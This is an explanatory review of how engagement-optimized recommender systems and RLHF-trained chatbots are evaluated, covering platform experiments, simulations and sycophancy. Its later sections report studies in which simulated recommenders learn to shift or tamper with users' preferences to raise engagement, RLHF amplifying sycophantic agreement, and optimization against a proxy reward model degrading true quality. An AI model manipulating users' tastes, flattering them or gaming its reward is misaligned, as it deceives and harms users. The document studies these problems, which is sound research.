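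The trials also included nobody under 18, the group at the centre of the lawsuits. Adults with severe depression may be less likely than most people to click on an invitation to a study and fill in surveys for two months.

A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't necessarily reveal a badly affected minority, because researchers observe each person either on the app or off it and can only compare averages. They could instead have the same people leave and return several times, and record their mood throughout. Anyone who felt much worse after each return would stand out, even if most participants hardly noticed a difference.

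## Platform tests of different objectives and of stronger optimization

Companies can test a ranking objective directly by changing it for millions of people while keeping the rest of the app the same. YouTube has described changes to its objective more openly than most companies have.

### From clicks to watch time to stars

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team valued video views above everything else. According to Business Insider, engineers applied machine learning to the recommender and set it to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply, and the team considered this a success until it looked at what viewers were doing. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a thumbnail that suggests match footage, but the video shows somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The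 next video is the same, and each one adds a click even though it disappoints the fan.

This resembles the turning-point claim, since YouTube optimized the same proxy harder and viewers apparently got a worse service. But the account comes from people who went on to fix the problem, and it includes no measure of satisfaction before and after YouTube introduced machine learning.

In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. It later reported that retention, or how regularly people come back, rose in the long term, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. YouTube was still pursuing growth when it made the change. In its 2012 explanation, it noted that the average household watched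 several hours of television a day and that the company had "a lot of growing to do".

Watch time was also a flawed objective. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Arab News describes a feature that promotes videos people would probably rank among the best they had watched recently.

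Even a perfect measure of viewer satisfaction would not account for anyone other than the viewer. YouTube acknowledges that some people may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. It therefore pays people to judge videos by published guidelines, trains a model on their judgements, and demotes "borderline" videos even if their viewers like them.

### How a survey answer enters the ranking

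Most viewers never answer a survey, so the company trains a model to predict what they would have said. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's formula:

final score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + other scores

Here s₁ is the predicted probability that this user would give a particular answer about this video, such as "I don't like it", and w₁ is its weight, presumably negative for a complaint. The other scores cover likes, follows and so on.

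In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a more cautious version that Meta tested. If the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus. If it is below 0.38, the video gets a penalty proportional to how far it falls below 0.38, so a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28. Videos in between keep their old score, which stops the least certain predictions from affecting the feed.

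*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, shows its survey question on about 0.5% of views and that users answer fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, while every view produces a watch time. A model that learns from both will mostly learn to predict watch time. Li and colleagues gave the survey answers their own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data couldn't overwrite, and used the result to adjust the main ranking slightly.

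People who answer surveys also differ from people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TikTok surveys 1,000 keen users, of whom 10% answer and 80% of those like the video, and 1,000 reluctant users, of whom 2% answer and 40% of those like it. The company receives 120 answers, 88 of them favourable, and concludes that 73% of users like the video. TikTok corrects for this by predicting each person's chance of answering and weighting their answer by the inverse of that chance. Each keen user's answer then counts as 10 and each reluctant user's as 50, which gives the correct 60%. The correction works only if the reluctant users who answer resemble those who don't.

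Even with these corrections, the predictions are poor. One platform told the 2024 workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports better results for a model that predicts whether a video matches a viewer's interests. When the model predicts a match, it is right 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% for the rule it replaced.

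Meta's model also takes the existing engagement predictions as inputs. It largely learns which mix of likes, shares and watch time goes with a good survey answer, so the survey data partly serve as a better way to choose the weights. If a useful video and one that is merely hard to stop watching have the same predicted engagement, the model can separate them only by using its other data on the videos and the viewer.

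Survey results also depend on the question asked. Workshop participants found that nearly every video passes a test as easy as "worth your time", and YouTube has offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can search for an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Answers to a question chosen this way are weak evidence of what users independently want.

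### Live tests of survey-based ranking

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, though several platforms said privately that ranking by some of their surveys did. Companies have since published more evidence. The longest of the recent tests, in *SaFRO* (2026), compared a ranking designed around satisfaction, used for 10% of Kuaishou's search traffic, with one that optimized engagement. The gap in retention kept widening over 60 days.

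| Test | Length | Signs of satisfaction | Use of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook Reels | Not given | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou | 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.5% to +0.9%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% to −1.1% | Watch time +0.5% to +0.6% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, Meta | 14 days | "Not interested" −2.6% | Sessions +0.03% |
| *SaFRO*, Kuaishou search | Two months | Fewer reworded searches | Higher retention |

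All four rankings improved the measures in both columns. This supports the divergence claim, because each company already had a heavily tuned ranking and found another that did better on users' answers or complaints. It also supports the correction claim, because the new rankings did not worsen anything the companies were measuring.

The results are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because companies are more likely to publish changes that worked and most of these tests were short. Meta and Kuaishou also evaluated their new rankings partly with the same questions whose answers they had trained the rankings to predict. Complaints are a more independent check, and reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% after TikTok launched its survey model.

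Bakhshi and colleagues tested which of three questions to users helped predict whether a person would come back the next day. Asking how likely people were to come back to the app for similar posts raised the prediction's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while asking whether the video had been worth their time did not improve it. A company that chooses questions by this test will drop the question about worth, although it sounds closest to users' considered wishes.

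That could be a mistake even by the company's own standard. The question about matching interests didn't significantly improve the predictions either, yet Meta says that ranking Reels by predicted answers to that kind of question increased retention. Even if someone's answer about one video is a poor predictor of whether they will visit tomorrow, a feed full of better videos can still bring people back. In 2020 Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

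Ranking changes have much less effect on what people say about an app as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite holdout comparisons that press accounts of Facebook's 2018 change left out. In a holdout test, the MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. The complaints about feed quality that Facebook collected that summer are therefore weaker evidence against MSI than they first appear.

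### Tests that looked bad at first

Cunningham and colleagues point out that saying a platform "maximizes engagement" can mean at least four things. Engagement can be a term in the ranking formula, the measure used to decide whether to launch a change, a team's goal for the year, or the goal of the whole company. Launch tests typically run for one or two weeks. Yearly goals depend on holdout groups that last six to twelve months, and their results can be the opposite of those from launch tests.

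When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users, removing some quality measures from their rankings, such as those against clickbait and ad-filled pages. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

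The delay makes sense because a misleading headline gets its click immediately, while it may take dozens of disappointments before someone opens the app less often. Notifications probably work the same way. thenote.app's *Thinking Fast & Slow for a Personalized Notification System* describes how Netflix, which sends hundreds of millions of messages a day, has to weigh immediate responses against the risk that people tire of them and opt out. An extra message may well bring a visit today, but people who have opted out won't see next month's messages.

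However, some early losses don't reverse. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the app was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 analysis found they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Early losses seem to reverse when the company has removed something users come to resent, but not when it has removed the personalization they came for.

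*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to make recommendations more varied had reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%. The team then used people's revisits as a ranking signal, which improved long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users. The earlier loss is ambiguous, because the extra variety might also have brought long-term benefits, or it might simply have shown people things they didn't want.

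### Return visits as the signal

If bait brings people back tomorrow but not next week, the timing of visits contains information about what users value. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build on this idea. They use psychologists' names, System 1 and System 2, for the impulsive and reflective selves in Kleinberg's model. Kleinberg's user either keeps coming or quits, whereas here every past visit raises the rate of later ones:

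visit rate at time t = μ + the sum, over past visits at times t′, of a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t − t′)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t − t′))

μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. A moreish session has a high a₁, the number of extra visits it directly causes through impulse. A useful session has a high a₂, the number it directly causes because the user got something out of it. The model assumes that the effect of impulse fades faster, so its decay rate, b₁, is larger than b₂, the decay rate for usefulness. In most of the simulations, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If time is in days, less than 2% of the effect of impulse remains a day after the visit, compared with 37% of the effect of usefulness. The system estimates the two effects separately by comparing when people return after different kinds of session, then ranks items by usefulness alone.

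Agarwal and colleagues proved that enough data will reveal both pulls, but only under assumptions that real feeds violate. One is that what a user sees doesn't depend on their earlier visits, while an ordinary feed uses data from every visit to choose what to show next. The assumption about fading matters even more, because the method can hardly separate the two pulls when they fade at the same speed. More than three weeks after the payments stopped in Allcott's experiment, people who had been paid to cut down were still using the apps less, so habits can last a long time. The model could count a lasting habit as usefulness, and Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction.

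The paper tests the method only on synthetic data generated by the model itself. In these tests, ranking by estimated usefulness gave the simulated user the highest possible benefit, and ranking by a mixture of usefulness and moreishness gave about half as much when the two qualities were slightly opposed. One test used 1,024 runs of 1,000 visits each. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data, so a company would have to pool data from many similar users.

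The paper also warns against using the number of daily visitors as the goal, because a company could raise that number by making every session so tempting to continue that the impulse to use the platform never has time to fade.

### Turning up the advertisements

No platform seems to have published a test of its ranking at several levels of optimization pressure, as the turning-point claim requires. One obstacle is the amount of experimentation needed. Cunningham and colleagues say that finding the weights that maximize long-term retention takes many large, long experiments, so companies can explore only a few of the possible combinations. The nearest substitutes are experiments on ad load, the amount of advertising people get.

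Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied the problem at Google, where an ordinary A/B test measures the effect of showing more advertisements before users have changed their behaviour. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call the change "ads blindness" when people become less likely to interact with advertisements and "sightedness" when they become more likely to. The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) explains that showing more advertisements means including worse ones, which people learn to ignore. Showing fewer advertisements earned Google less at first but more later, so its mobile ad load had apparently been too high even for its own long-term revenue. The company cut the number of advertisements on mobile devices by 50%.

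The music service Pandora tested more levels of advertising, randomly assigning almost 35 million listeners to nine ad loads for 21 months. The highest group had more than twice as many advertisements as the lowest. Listening fell roughly linearly as advertisements increased. According to Toulouse School of Economics (2019), the long-run effect was three times what a month-long experiment would have found. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which listening took over a year to settle at its new level.

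A one-month test can miss a turning point if the effect in the first month is only a third of the eventual effect. Suppose people would listen for 20 hours a month without advertisements, and each additional advertisement per hour eventually reduces listening by one hour a month, but by only a third of an hour in the first month. These numbers are invented, except for the three-to-one ratio.

| Ads per hour | Ads heard in the first month | Hours of listening in the long run | Ads heard per month in the long run |
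|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | 16 | 64 |
| 8 | 139 | 12 | 96 |
| 10 | 167 | 10 | 100 |
| 12 | 192 | 8 | 96 |
| 16 | 235 | 4 | 64 |

After a month, playing 16 advertisements per hour looks very successful. In the long run, people hear no more advertisements in total than they would with four per hour, because they have nearly stopped listening. Whether Pandora was anywhere near the point where adding advertisements reduces the total heard is a separate question. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) mentions an agreement with management to leave out the policy implications for the company.

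The target in that table is the company's. If time spent listening indicates what listeners want, Pandora's results show a decline from the lowest level of advertising tested, without the initial rise that the turning-point claim predicts. Most people would rather have no interruptions, so even the first advertisement makes listening worse, whereas the first steps of ranking usually help by removing posts that nobody wants. The experiments are good evidence that users react slowly and that short tests understate the reaction, but they can't show whether ranking has a turning point or where it would be.

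A company could test how the weight its recommender puts on watch time affects users by randomly assigning them to five groups with different weights, keeping those weights fixed for a year, and asking the users in each group whether their time was well spent.

### Which repairs companies keep

Platforms have lost little by fixing their objectives when users themselves dislike the content. This was true of fixes aimed at clickbait and tabloid videos, and of removing the weight on Facebook's angry reaction. YouTube had another reason to demote borderline videos, because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. It began demoting them in 2019, and says that people in the United States then spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

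Companies disagree about how often these repairs can be made with little loss of engagement. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, and notes that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos about the Earth's shape. But YouTube had been recommending flat-earth videos less, which also reduces views. Zuckerberg's account fits better with the experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by about 9%.

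A company also accepts a loss more readily on a measure it no longer uses to judge itself. YouTube accepted a 20% fall in views because it had decided that watch time was a better measure of success. By contrast, Facebook rejected the first version of its "bad for the world" demotion because people opened the app less often, and it still wanted visits.

Retention is probably a better proxy for users' welfare than clicks, because people tend to abandon things that disappoint them. But they also return out of habit, or because all their friends are there, like the students who would have paid for TikTok to disappear. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-day test can't establish longer-run value to users. The published fixes mostly show that companies can correct a short-term proxy when it conflicts with their own long-term interests. Stronger evidence for the correction claim would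 be a company knowingly keeping a change that its users preferred on reflection but that permanently reduced retention, and none of these tests ended that way.

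## Evidence on whether ranking changes users and creators

Ranking for long-term engagement avoids some of the problems of ranking for clicks, but it can also reward a system for changing what users like. Suppose a man watches ten minutes of gardening videos a day, while true crime fans watch forty minutes of crime videos. A system rewarded for his next click will show him gardening videos, but one rewarded for his viewing over a year might score higher by showing him crime videos that he mostly skips at first, if they eventually turn him into a fan.

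The second system would be doing what the user-change claim alleges, even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

### Having an incentive and acting on it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three claims about incentives that people often confuse. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would teach that behaviour to a system with enough capacity and data. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. In the gardening example, the incentive is present as long as the man's tastes can change. Training on next clicks hides it. Training on a year's viewing may reveal it, but the system could still fail to pursue it because tastes change too slowly for it to detect.

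Krueger and colleagues tested whether a seemingly harmless change in training can reveal an incentive. In one test, a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point on the next turn. They trained it to maximize only its score on the current turn, so it should never have made the trade, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many programs now made the trade, because copies that had recently done so tended to have higher scores when the loop compared them.

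A company that chooses rankings by A/B test is running something like an outer loop around the ranking model. Each version of the ranking may only predict immediate reactions, as X's mostly does, but the company keeps the version whose users are most active weeks later. A version that happened to make its users easier to engage would therefore have an advantage in the test. Longer tests help a company notice the damage from clickbait, but they also give changes in users more time to affect the result.

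Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing a topic at the top of the page always increased a reader's interest in it, and readers who disliked the top story visited less. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks better, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%, apparently because weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive.

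The researchers emphasize that they built the change in readers into the simulation, so it can't show that real readers change this way. It does show that a company could make a system more manipulative without altering its stated objective.

### Simulated users who become easier to please

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the long-term incentive using simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Every user's taste started near 130° and drifted towards whatever the user expected the feed to serve well. Users chose more predictably near two other points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there.

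Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over the whole simulation. The second used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase total reward over time. The second recommender pushed most users into one small region of the circle. The first pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

The researchers then scored users' choices in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They also trained versions of the recommender whose objective included the last two scores.

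| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, broader objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, broader objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its items had roughly no value when judged by users' original tastes. The broader objective largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues say it lowered engagement slightly, which seems like an understatement, since the long-term system's engagement fell by 30%. The exact figure means little for real companies because it depends on the simulated users.

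The paper deliberately uses a set-up in which the long-term system would act on its incentive, and acknowledges that real settings may differ. It also recognizes that its remedy could hold people back by continuing to serve their original tastes when they have good reasons to change them.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) similarly distinguish incentive from behaviour. They call user tampering learnable if a recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing users' opinions or interests. A recommender exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

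One simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

Suppose each right-wing article raises this user's chance of clicking a left-wing one by five percentage points (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. If articles couldn't change the user, including the seven right-wing ones would reduce the total, so showing them to get more clicks is tampering.

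The recommender learned a strategy of this kind and used it on every user except the centrist. It first identified which side the user was on, then mostly showed articles from the other side, and finally switched to the user's own side.

One objection is that Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarizing effect. They based it on studies of social media users but call their version "greatly simplified". Reducing like-minded content on Facebook didn't measurably change political attitudes, so the effect may be weak or absent on real feeds.

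The recommender also had an unusually easy problem, with only three possible actions and a clear reward within 30 steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple learning method that provably converges on the best strategy. The result therefore shows that tampering was the best strategy in this small environment, but not that a large system learning from noisy data would find it.

The definition is also broad enough to cover changes that most users would welcome. For example, a chess app would be exploiting user tampering if it showed easy lessons first because people who understand them go on to enjoy harder ones.

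### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Field experiments have since shown that feeds can change people, though it is harder to show that an optimizer exploits those changes. In one experiment, X users who turned ranking on followed new accounts and changed some of their opinions.

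In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video app tried to get people to go to bed by having 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late. For a random 10% of users, it raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had been served one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

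Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign. It was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, although the app had stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders gave it new data, and it adjusted their feeds. Games, anime and celebrity news gained a larger share, while books and cars lost some. If this is right, the recommender detected tastes that people already had.

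To check whether the reminders worked mainly as advertisements for celebrities, the researchers separated what the app recommended from the share of recommendations that people watched. The categories that gained most in the feed tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. The share of recommendations watched rose in almost every category, and the increases did not tend to be larger in the categories those fans already watched. This counts against the advertising explanation and fits a system that had become better at choosing videos.

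But people may also have changed. Someone who stays up late for a week may get used to it, and Allcott's experiment found that phone habits last for weeks. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed. That is reasonable, but both habit and changes to the feed could have contributed. The size of the effect is also surprising. Their estimate implies that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, even though each reminder generally lasted under 30 seconds.

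The experiment shows that briefly changing what people see in a feed can lead to weeks of extra use, even when the company wanted less. It didn't measure whether people were worse off, and the company, not the recommender, had chosen to promote the videos.

### Telling exploitation from ordinary learning

When someone watches more and more crime videos, the recommender may have learned their tastes or changed them, and the viewing record can look the same either way. Experiments with bots can isolate the learning because bots have no tastes to change, but detecting a change in taste requires people. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched their bots from far-right to moderate videos, the resulting change in recommendations had to come from YouTube.

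Testing whether ranking changes users requires a randomized experiment that lasts months. A company could randomly assign some users to a ranking trained on immediate reactions and others to a ranking trained on a year's engagement. It could then offer both groups the same videos to see whether their tastes had diverged.

Evidence that a recommender changes users' tastes and keeps them watching wouldn't prove exploitation, because a good film service does the same by showing people films they turn out to love. Such evidence wouldn't show whether the training favoured certain recommendations because of their effect on later tastes.

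Context swapping, a method from Krueger and colleagues, could help test whether an optimizer exploits changes that rankings cause in users. A company could tune one ranking on users who stay with the same version for months, and another on users it moves between versions every day, so that no version gets much credit for changes it caused. If only the first process produced a ranking that steered people towards tastes that lead to more engagement, that would be strong evidence that the optimizer was exploiting the change in tastes. Finding no difference would be less informative, because swapping worked in Krueger's simplest tests but failed in the news simulation.

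### How likes teach people to express outrage

Creators can change without a recommender learning anything about them, because they can see which posts do well. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this among ordinary Twitter users. They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets to recognize moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation, and the other half about a passenger whom United Airlines had dragged off a plane.

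When someone's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the person expressed 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The estimate adjusts for how much they tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they already knew what their followers liked.

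Some outside event could still have caused both the likes and the next day's outrage. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated Twitter. Participants read a feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outrage earned more likes, people chose it increasingly often. The feed also affected their choices before they had received any likes. In the first experiment, people who had seen a mostly outraged feed were about five times as likely to pick the outraged tweet as the neutral one on their first choice.

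The participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what a network rewards but don't show how much they care about those rewards in ordinary life. The study also measured what people wrote rather than how they felt, so they may not have been any angrier.

This evidence doesn't test ranking directly, but ranking determines how many people see a post and therefore how many can like it, so promoting outrage would plausibly lead people to write more of it. However, a 2–3% response to a doubling of feedback is small, and the weaker effect on experienced users suggests that the effect doesn't keep compounding.

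### Publishers after a change in ranking

Newspapers offer a cleaner test because they often publish the same article under different print and online headlines, and Facebook ranks only the online version. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched print and online headlines from eleven major US newspapers between 2017 and 2024 and measured the headlines' political slant by comparing their wording with the language of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Online headlines were more slanted than print headlines, usually to the left, though the *Wall Street Journal*'s leaned further right.

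On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. The slant of online headlines then moved closer to that of the print headlines for the same stories, so a change in the news can't easily explain the shift. Something else in the newsrooms might have changed at the same time, but the result is good evidence that publishers adjust to ranking. It is less clearly evidence about outrage, because online headlines remained as negative as before.

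Shen also built a model of readers, Facebook and newspapers, which implies that removing Facebook's extra weight on slant would eliminate about 90% of the additional slant online. That figure is much less certain than the before-and-after comparison, because the model assumes that newspapers choose the slant of their posts to get Facebook to recommend them. Under that assumption, removing the reward was likely to remove most of the slant.

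Instagram's push for video in 2022 produced a slower response. Bauer and Soulié (2025), in *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, examined about 23,000 posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines. Likes and comments on video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, but publishers increased the share of posts with video by only 5% on average. Most of that increase came after July, when Instagram promised to reconsider the change after users protested. Making videos takes skill and staff, which may explain the delay, but publishers might also have been copying TikTok. Their videos became shorter and technically better, so adapting to the ranking wasn't obviously bad for viewers.

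*Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a LinkedIn system that estimates how much each member's future posting depends on feedback, then shows posts more widely when the extra feedback is likely to encourage the people who wrote them to post more. In live experiments, the system increased posting without making the feed measurably worse for readers. This is direct evidence that ranking can change how much people create, but not that it changes what they write about.

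The details of a ranking may matter as much as its objective. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) treats creators as competitors for a fixed amount of attention and predicts what content they would produce under different rankings. In this model, creators do best with broadly appealing content when the system experiments a lot with what it shows people, and by specializing when it experiments little. A company could do this calculation before launching a ranking, but it would still have to check whether real creators responded as predicted.

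### Users who game a ranking together

Users can also manipulate rankings. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. Some do this in organized campaigns, for instance to promote books by authors from marginalized groups whom they believe TikTok suppresses.

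These campaigns can work because many recommenders look for patterns shared by many users and discard the weak ones. Suppose 90 readers give a bestseller a rating of 1, and 10 others give a niche book a rating of 1. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the number of readers, or about 9.5 and 3.2. If the system discards anything below 3.5, it loses the pattern shared by the ten niche readers. If 20 of the bestseller's fans also give the niche book a rating of 0.5, the weaker pattern rises to about 3.7, so the system keeps it and can recommend the niche book to the ten people who want it. If the 20 fans had rated the niche book above the bestseller, the system would have started recommending it to them as well.

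Fedorova and colleagues used data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read, to simulate a campaign by mainstream readers to influence recommendations. They trained a recommender on altered records in which 80% of the readers who preferred the most popular books had each added one of ten niche titles. Recommendations for niche readers improved greatly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so the simulation is better evidence that the method can work than that it often does.

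In the mathematical model, a successful campaign of insincere ratings also benefits a platform that measures its success by engagement, because those ratings count as engagement. A company that looks only at engagement could mistake a protest against its recommendations for enthusiasm. Bots and propagandists can use the same method without benefiting minority readers.

### Why the evidence is stronger for creators

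The evidence that creators adapt is much stronger than the evidence that recommenders exploit changes in users. Shen's before-and-after comparison, which uses print headlines as a baseline, is close to an ideal test of adaptation. Its results are also consistent with the complaints publishers and political parties made after Facebook's 2018 change. The remaining doubt is mostly about how large and how harmful the adaptation is, because the measured responses are often small and some may have improved the content.

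Experiments have established that a feed can change users' opinions and habits, but not that any deployed system selected content for that purpose. This isn't surprising, because a recommender would have to detect a slow change in someone's tastes among thousands of other influences, whereas a publisher can read Facebook's announcement and check its traffic the next morning. That difficulty may shrink as companies train more capable systems on longer records of behaviour. In Krueger's simulation, the behaviour of the weaker recommenders did not predict what the stronger ones would do.

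## Language models trained on human approval

Companies train chatbots, like recommender systems, on people's reactions, but a chatbot writes its answers instead of choosing them from a pool of posts. Language models are easier to study than feeds in one respect, because researchers can train a model harder and harder on the same proxy and score it at each stage. No platform seems to have published such a test of the turning-point claim.

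### From ratings to a reward model

Training begins with a model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. The model then writes its own answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, researchers call this last stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

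Training needs far more scores than people could supply, so the developer builds a reward model to predict their judgements. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives every answer a number, and the developer adjusts it until the numbers fit the raters' choices. The usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, is

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

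Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model might lose much of what it learned from good examples and write whatever odd text the reward model overrates. The objective is

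average reward − (1/β) × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the two models are identical. A larger β makes the penalty lighter, so training favors reward more strongly.

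*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a formula for the ideal result of this training. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters slightly prefer the agreeing answer, by 55 to 45, which gives it a lead of 0.2 points. (All these numbers are invented.)

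| Push for reward (β) | Chance that the model agrees | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.003 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 93% | 1.27 |

The raters were nearly indifferent, but a strong enough push produces a model that almost always agrees.

### Where the turning point falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Paying people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimized a language model against each of these proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

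They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. If d is the square root of KL, these curves fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25 (also invented values), the peak is at d = 2, where KL is 4 and the gold score is 1. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so for a given a and b, the number of answers, n, determines the score.

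| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
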